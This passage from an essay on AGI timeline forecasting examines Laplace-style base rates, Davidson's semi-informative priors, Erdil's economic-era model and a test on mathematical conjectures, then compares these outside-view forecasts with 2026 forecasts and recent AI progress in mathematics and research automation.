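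Erdil also tried a distribution that makes very long eras more likely, which gave a later forecast. He preferred the version above because the alternative assigned substantial probability to thousands of further doublings, which may be physically impossible. Like the Chilean earthquake calculation, the preferred version leaves out the virtual success. Adding it changes the exponent to −3, which raises the chance of a new era within two doublings to 20% and lowers the median to about 7 doublings.

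Erdil thought that if a new era began in the next hundred years or so, there was a 65% chance that AI would be the cause. He saw no other technology with both the growth and the means to take over the economy. He went no higher because the cause might be something nobody has noticed yet, just as industry didn't stand out in 1400. Multiplying the 65% by the chance of a new era within two doublings gives about a 9% chance that AI starts one in that time. The chance of AGI would be somewhat higher, since Erdil expected AGI to follow soon after a new era with any other cause.

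Erdil then asked how strong the evidence would have to be to justify even odds of a new era within two doublings. A 14% chance means odds of about 6 to 1 against, so the current state of the world would have to be about six times as likely if a new era were less than two doublings away as if it were further off. Erdil accepted that the state of AI fitted a transition two to five doublings away better than any other date, but thought the evidence fell far short of that factor. With the virtual success included, a factor of about four would be enough.

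Erdil later gave much sooner dates than a median of 11 doublings would imply. In Epoch AI's podcast *Disagreements on AGI timelines*, he and Matthew Barnett argue about how soon AI will transform the economy. According to *Summary of Epoch’s AI timelines podcast*, Erdil's median for US economic growth above 5% a year was around 2055 to 2060, and Barnett's was 2035 to 2040. Growth of 5% in one country is easier to reach than a new era for the world economy, so Erdil's view may have changed less than the difference in dates would imply.

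The main objection in the comments on Erdil's essay was that history may not divide into eras. On this view, growth has accelerated smoothly for about ten thousand years, because more people produce more ideas and better technology supports more people. Growth stopped accelerating in the twentieth century when population growth slowed, and AI that could replace human workers would make it accelerate again. If so, the ends of foraging and farming are not two events of the same kind, and the time between them can't be used to estimate a rate.

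Erdil replied that smooth acceleration can't easily explain two centuries of nearly constant growth per person in the United States and Britain. He said it also doesn't explain why industry began in Britain and the Netherlands when China and India had far more people. He later conceded that the historical data gave less reason to reject the smooth model than he had thought, though he still wouldn't trust the model to predict the next transition. Another commenter doubted that anyone could extrapolate from two past transitions. Erdil agreed that the evidence was scant but said forecasters had nothing better to go on.

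## Objections, rival outside-view forecasts and the record so far

The time-invariant rule bases its AGI forecast only on how long people have been trying to build AGI. Davidson objects in *Report on Semi-Informative Priors* that we know a good deal more than that, and that ignoring the rest makes the forecasts too high. Laplace's rule would give the same forecast for a ladder to the moon as for AGI if people had spent equally long trying to build each.

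For AGI, Laplace's rule gives a 50% chance of success in the first year of effort, which nobody familiar with research projects should have believed in 1956. The time-invariant rule is even worse at the start. Before any time has passed (T = 0), it gives a 100% chance of success over any horizon, however short. In the summer of 1957, after one year of failure, it would have given a 91% chance (10/11) of AGI arriving within the next ten years.

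### Virtual years of failure

Davidson replaces Laplace's 50% first-trial probability with one based on comparable projects. If that probability is 1/M, the chance of success in the next year after N failed years is 1/(N + M), compared with 1/(N + 2) under Laplace's rule. Davidson has also written the formula as 1/(N + M + 2), but that would make the first-year chance 1/(M + 2) instead of 1/M.

The same change works for the time-invariant rule, which amounts to a flat prior on the rate λ. Multiplying that prior by e^(−λM), the probability of M quiet years, turns it into a true probability distribution with an average of 1/M events a year. After T real years without success, the weights are proportional to e^(−λ(T + M)), so the chance of AGI within t years is

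t/(T + M + t).

The forecaster has in effect added M virtual years of failure to the record. Converting years to months multiplies T, M and t by 12 and leaves the forecast unchanged, so this version also solves the seismologists' problem. The table shows the effect of different values of M, with years counted from 1956.

| First-year chance | AGI by mid-2036, from mid-2022 | Same, with half a virtual success | AGI by mid-2036, from December 2026 | Median year, from mid-2022 |
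|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time-invariant rule (M = 0) | 17.5% | 9.2% | 12.0% | 2088 |
| 1/100 | 7.8% | 5.5% | 5.3% | 2188 |
| 1/300 | 3.7% | 3.1% | 2.5% | 2388 |
| 1/1,000 | 1.3% | 1.2% | 0.9% | 3088 |

Sevilla and Erdil complain that Davidson gives little reason for using one virtual success. Davidson thinks anything from a half to one is reasonable, and judging by the table, the choice seems to matter much less when the first-year chance is low. With M at 300, using half a virtual success instead of one lowers the forecast for 2036 by 0.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 points under the time-invariant rule.

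### Choosing the first-trial probability

M is hard to choose, and the choice matters because 300 virtual years easily outweigh 66 real ones. Davidson uses four reference classes, which are groups of past cases that resemble AGI in some way, and gives the most weight to ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build. Such fields have often succeeded within decades. For example, physicists didn't know about the strong nuclear force in 1930, and by 1945 they had built an atom bomb. Davidson admits to picking successes, and concludes only that AGI should have been given a 5% to 50% chance of arriving in the field's first fifty years. The formula above then puts M between 50 and 950, which gives first-year chances that Davidson rounds to 1/50 and 1/1,000.

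Another class contains technologies that transformed work and society, of which Davidson counts two, the Neolithic and Industrial Revolutions. Davidson assumes that the annual chance of a third rises with the pace of technological progress. That assumption puts the chance in 1957 between 1/130 and 1/40, whereas two in ten thousand years would otherwise make a third very unlikely in any given year. AGI is only one of the technologies that could transform society, so Davidson caps AGI's first-year chance at 1/100.

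The remaining two reference classes carry little weight. One is other exciting technologies that researchers are now working towards. Giving all of them a high chance would mean predicting far more breakthroughs than recent decades have produced. The other is notable mathematical conjectures, whose history suggests a 6% chance of AGI by 2036.

Davidson settles on a first-year chance of about 1/300, which gives a 4% chance of AGI by 2036, counting from the end of 2020. Davidson calls the judgements behind this estimate highly subjective. Reviewers suggested other reference classes, including ancient ambitions such as immortality and turning lead into gold, which would make M much larger. Epoch AI's guide gives Davidson's first-trial probability as 4%, apparently confusing it with the chance of AGI by 2036. A 4% chance in the first year would lead to about 15% by 2036.

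Davidson finds that 64 years without AGI tend to rule out a probability above 15% that it arrives by 2036, but don't justify one below 5%. To reach 1%, a forecaster would have to assume that AGI already looked extremely hard in 1956, or use evidence from outside the framework.

Sevilla and Erdil also describe Jonas Moss's approach, which picks a natural unit of time, applies Laplace's uniform prior to it, and converts that prior for use with other units. If Ada and Byron agreed that the decade was the natural unit, Byron could still count in years, using the one-year prior implied by Ada's. Both would then give a second quiet decade a probability of 2/3. A uniform prior on the chance of a quiet decade weights each yearly rate λ in proportion to e^(−10λ), so a natural unit of ten years is equivalent to ten virtual years of failure. Davidson's 1/300 corresponds to a natural unit of 300 years,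 over which AGI would have had an even chance.

Sevilla and Erdil agree that informed priors are better when a forecaster has reference classes to draw on, but they defend their formula as quicker because it avoids a series of complex choices. That is a reasonable defence when someone has five minutes to answer a question. For AGI, though, skipping those choices raises the forecast for 2036 from 3.7% or 7.8% to 17.5%, which is a large difference to accept for the sake of speed.

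### A rate that changes

The rule also assumes a constant rate, and adding virtual years doesn't fix that. A year of AI research in 1960 counts for as much as a year in 2026, although the field now has far more researchers, money and computing power. Davidson tries to correct for this by counting researchers or computing power instead of years.

A typical research field grows by about 4% a year, so Davidson counts each 4% of growth as one trial. At the 11% growth Davidson assumes for AI research, a year contains 2.75 trials. If the field had grown at that rate since 1956, the 64 years to 2020 would contain 176 trials and the 16 years to 2036 another 44. With M at 300, the chance of AGI by 2036 would then be 44/(176 + 300 + 44), or 8.5%. Davidson's own central estimate is 8% when trials are based on the number of researchers, twice the estimate when they are based on calendar years.

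For computing power, Davidson counts each 20% increase in the computation used for the largest AI system as one trial. He bases this on an OpenAI analysis of image recognition, which suggested that 1% more researchers helped about as much as 5% more computation. Alternative versions give AGI a 50% chance by the time one system has used as much computation as a human brain performs in thirty years, or as much as evolution needed to produce the brain. Davidson's central estimate is a 15% chance of AGI by 2036, assuming that spending on computation reaches $1 billion by then and the cost of computation falls a hundredfold.

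Davidson's overall estimate gives each of the three kinds of trial a starting weight of 30%, and gives 10% to the possibility that AGI is impossible. Versions that made AGI more likely before 2021 then lose weight, because it didn't arrive. The result is an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with a range from 1% to 18%.

This meets the objection only in part. With steady growth, these versions use a higher rate, but one that stays constant rather than climbing as the field nears its goal. Davidson tested a model in which researchers must complete several steps to reach AGI, and found that after a few decades its probability of success on the next trial was within a factor of two of the simpler model's. But the two agree because the step model includes no information about how many steps remain. The framework excludes such information by design, and a forecaster who has it can't rely on the agreement.

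### A test on mathematical conjectures

Forecasters can test the rule only once on AGI, but they can test it on hundreds of unsolved problems in mathematics. In late 2022 Nuño Sempere, the forecaster who had compared yearly and daily trials for AGI, listed 206 open conjectures and the years they were posed. Sempere then used ordinary Laplace's rule with yearly trials to simulate how many would be resolved. The 90% intervals were 6 to 16 within three years, 11 to 24 within five, and 23 to 40 within ten.

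The test also bears on the time-invariant rule, because most of the conjectures are old and the two rules give similar forecasts for old conjectures. For a conjecture open for twenty years, the chance of a solution in the next year is 4.5% under Laplace's rule and 4.8% under the time-invariant rule. If the number solved fell outside the 99% interval, Sempere planned to become more sceptical of Laplace's rule and then try the time-invariant version or extra virtual trials. The three-year check was due around the start of 2026, but nobody appears to have published a count of how many conjectures on the list have been solved.

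In the meantime, AI has begun to solve many open problems at a time. In February, Semafor's *AI solves tens of unsolved math problems* (2026) reported that AI tools had helped solve around 100 of Paul Erdős's 1,179 problems. Some of the early successes came from searching the literature for existing solutions to similar problems. Google DeepMind's *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (2026) describes a system that attempted 353 Erdős problems and solved 9, including two that had been open for 56 years, for a few hundred dollars per problem. The system also proved 44 of 492 conjectures from an encyclopedia of integer sequences.

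Nine out of 353 isn't surprising by itself. Erdős died in 1996, so his problems are all about thirty years old or older, and the time-invariant rule would allow up to about 11 solutions in a year. But the nine solutions had the same cause, and Sempere's intervals treat the conjectures as independent. Sempere agreed with a commenter that their chances were probably correlated, which would make the experiment more like one draw than many. With correlated solutions, the true intervals should be much wider than 6 to 16, and even a count inside them would be weaker support for the rule than it looks.

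The rate can also jump when a new method arrives, which the rule does not take into account. In May 2026 an OpenAI model helped solve an 80-year-old Erdős problem. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* quotes the OpenAI researcher Sébastien Bubeck as saying that this would have seemed laughable even "a month ago". For a problem that old, the rule gives a 0.1% chance of a solution in the next month, and a slightly lower chance after each month of failure.

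AI researchers didn't expect the jump either. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers. Their median date for AI solving a major open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems.

### Epoch AI's review of forecasts

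In January 2023 Epoch AI published a review of the leading forecasts of AGI and transformative AI, covering five explicit models and five judgement-based forecasts. The review didn't include the time-invariant rule, so the last row of the table adds the rule's figures as of mid-2022, counting from 1956.

| Forecast | Type | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors | Inside view | 8% | 47% | 78% |
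| Whole brain emulation | Inside view | 1% | 25% | 88% |
| Davidson's semi-informative priors | Outside view | 6% | 11% | 20% |
| Erdil's economic eras | Outside view | 3% | 8% | 21% |
| Insights-based model | Outside view | 4% | 8% | 15% |
| Survey of AI researchers (2022) | Judgement | 12% | 40% | 74% |
| Metaculus | Judgement | 29% | 63% | 83% |
| Samotsvety | Judgement | 28% | 60% | 89% |
| Ajeya Cotra | Judgement | 15% | 60% | 97% |
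| Holden Karnofsky | Judgement | 24% | 44% | 67% |
| Time-invariant rule | Not in the review | 11% | 30% | 54% |

Cotra's biological anchors model estimates how much computation AGI needs by comparison with the brain and evolution, and then when someone will be able to afford it. The insights-based model starts from a guess at the share of necessary discoveries already made and assumes the rest will come at the historical pace. Metaculus is a website that combines many people's forecasts.

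The three outside-view models gave probabilities of 8% to 11% by 2050, far below the 47% from biological anchors and the 40% to 63% from judgement-based forecasts. Epoch AI attributed the gap between the models mainly to the outside view's long tails, which leave a lot of probability on dates centuries away. It also suspected that most judgement-based forecasters were extrapolating recent progress. Samotsvety had just moved its forecast dates much earlier, largely because its members had shifted from outside-view to inside-view models.

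The time-invariant rule gives higher figures than any of the outside-view models because it has no virtual years of failure. Its figures are very close to Epoch AI's weighted average of all five models, which was 27% by 2050 and 54% by 2100, with a median of 2089 compared with the rule's 2088. The match is a coincidence, because half of the average's weight came from biological anchors, with a median of 2052, and most of the rest came from models with medians after 2100.

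### Forecasts in 2026

The median Metaculus forecast for AGI was 2039 when Epoch AI recorded it in October 2022. By February 2026, Metaculus forecasters gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*.

Other forecasts from 2026 are further apart. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (roughly, "Can anyone score the AGI 2027 forecast?"), compares several of them. LEAP, a panel of experts and experienced forecasters run by the Forecasting Research Institute, gave a median of 2050 in a survey that closed in May. LEAP defines AGI as a system that beats the top 10% of experts at 90% of non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the human cost. The investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report* predicts "AGI 2027". Lee objects that Benaich gives no definition, so nobody will be able to check the prediction in a year's time.

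The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, has changed its forecast dates several times in 2026. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead moved their median for AI that can replace a company's software engineers more than a year earlier, with Kokotajlo's going from late 2029 to mid-2028 (*Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues went further (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*). Assuming no deliberate slowdown, they expect AI to replace human AI researchers in 2027 and give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

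Their main reason was an estimate by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically. METR guessed that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists other revisions that followed METR's report, including that of Dwarkesh Patel, who now expects superintelligence by 2030.

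### Which methods have come closer

AGI's absence so far is weak evidence about which method is better. In mid-2022 the time-invariant rule gave a 94% chance of no AGI by December 2026. Metaculus gave a 29% chance of AGI by 2030, which implies at least a 71% chance of none by now. The absence therefore favours the rule by a factor of at most 1.3.

Forecasts of smaller milestones are more informative, and people who extrapolated AI's own trends have done better on them. Todd scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated AI the most. AI experts also underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Most forecasters on the LEAP panel expected AI to complete three-hour software tasks 80% of the time by the end of 2026, and it reached that level in April.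 Todd's own forecast for FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, was 32% by the end of 2026; the best score in September was 94%.

Todd blames some of these errors on uncertainty, in early 2025, over whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue or fall back to the earlier average. Forecasters who assumed a rate between the two underestimated progress. *AI 2027*, which assumed continued acceleration, was among the most accurate forecasts, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) found events moving 70% to 90% as fast as the scenario predicted. But most forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment and economic growth by now, so the results don't all favour the fastest forecasts. None of these results measures how well a base rate predicts AGI itself.

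Davidson defends the outside view as a starting point, which a forecaster should then adjust for evidence about AI. The inside view depends on knowing which steps lead to AGI, and people can easily be wrong about that. Its forecasts have also been unstable. Three months before METR's report, the most aggressive version of the model that Lifland and colleagues use gave less than a 4% chance of progress as fast as they now infer.

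In 2021 Davidson thought the framework's near-term forecasts were too high, because the AI systems of the time were nowhere near AGI. Evidence about how close current systems are to AGI now raises the forecast, but forecasters disagree about how much. Applied in December 2026, the time-invariant rule gives a 1.5% chance of AGI by the end of 2027. To raise that to 50%, the middle of the range Lifland and colleagues give, a forecaster needs evidence about 66 times as likely if AGI arrives by then as if it doesn't. If the forecaster starts from Davidson's first-year chance of 1/300 instead, the factor is about 350.

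Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, doubts that METR's report is such strong evidence. The report concerns the automation of AI research, and AI that excels at research on itself might still need data from other fields that is slow to collect. People who expect a long wait for AGI usually expect collecting this data to cause the delay. If they are right, we would see much the same acceleration at Anthropic whether AGI was one year away or twenty, so METR's finding would supply very little of the factor of 66.
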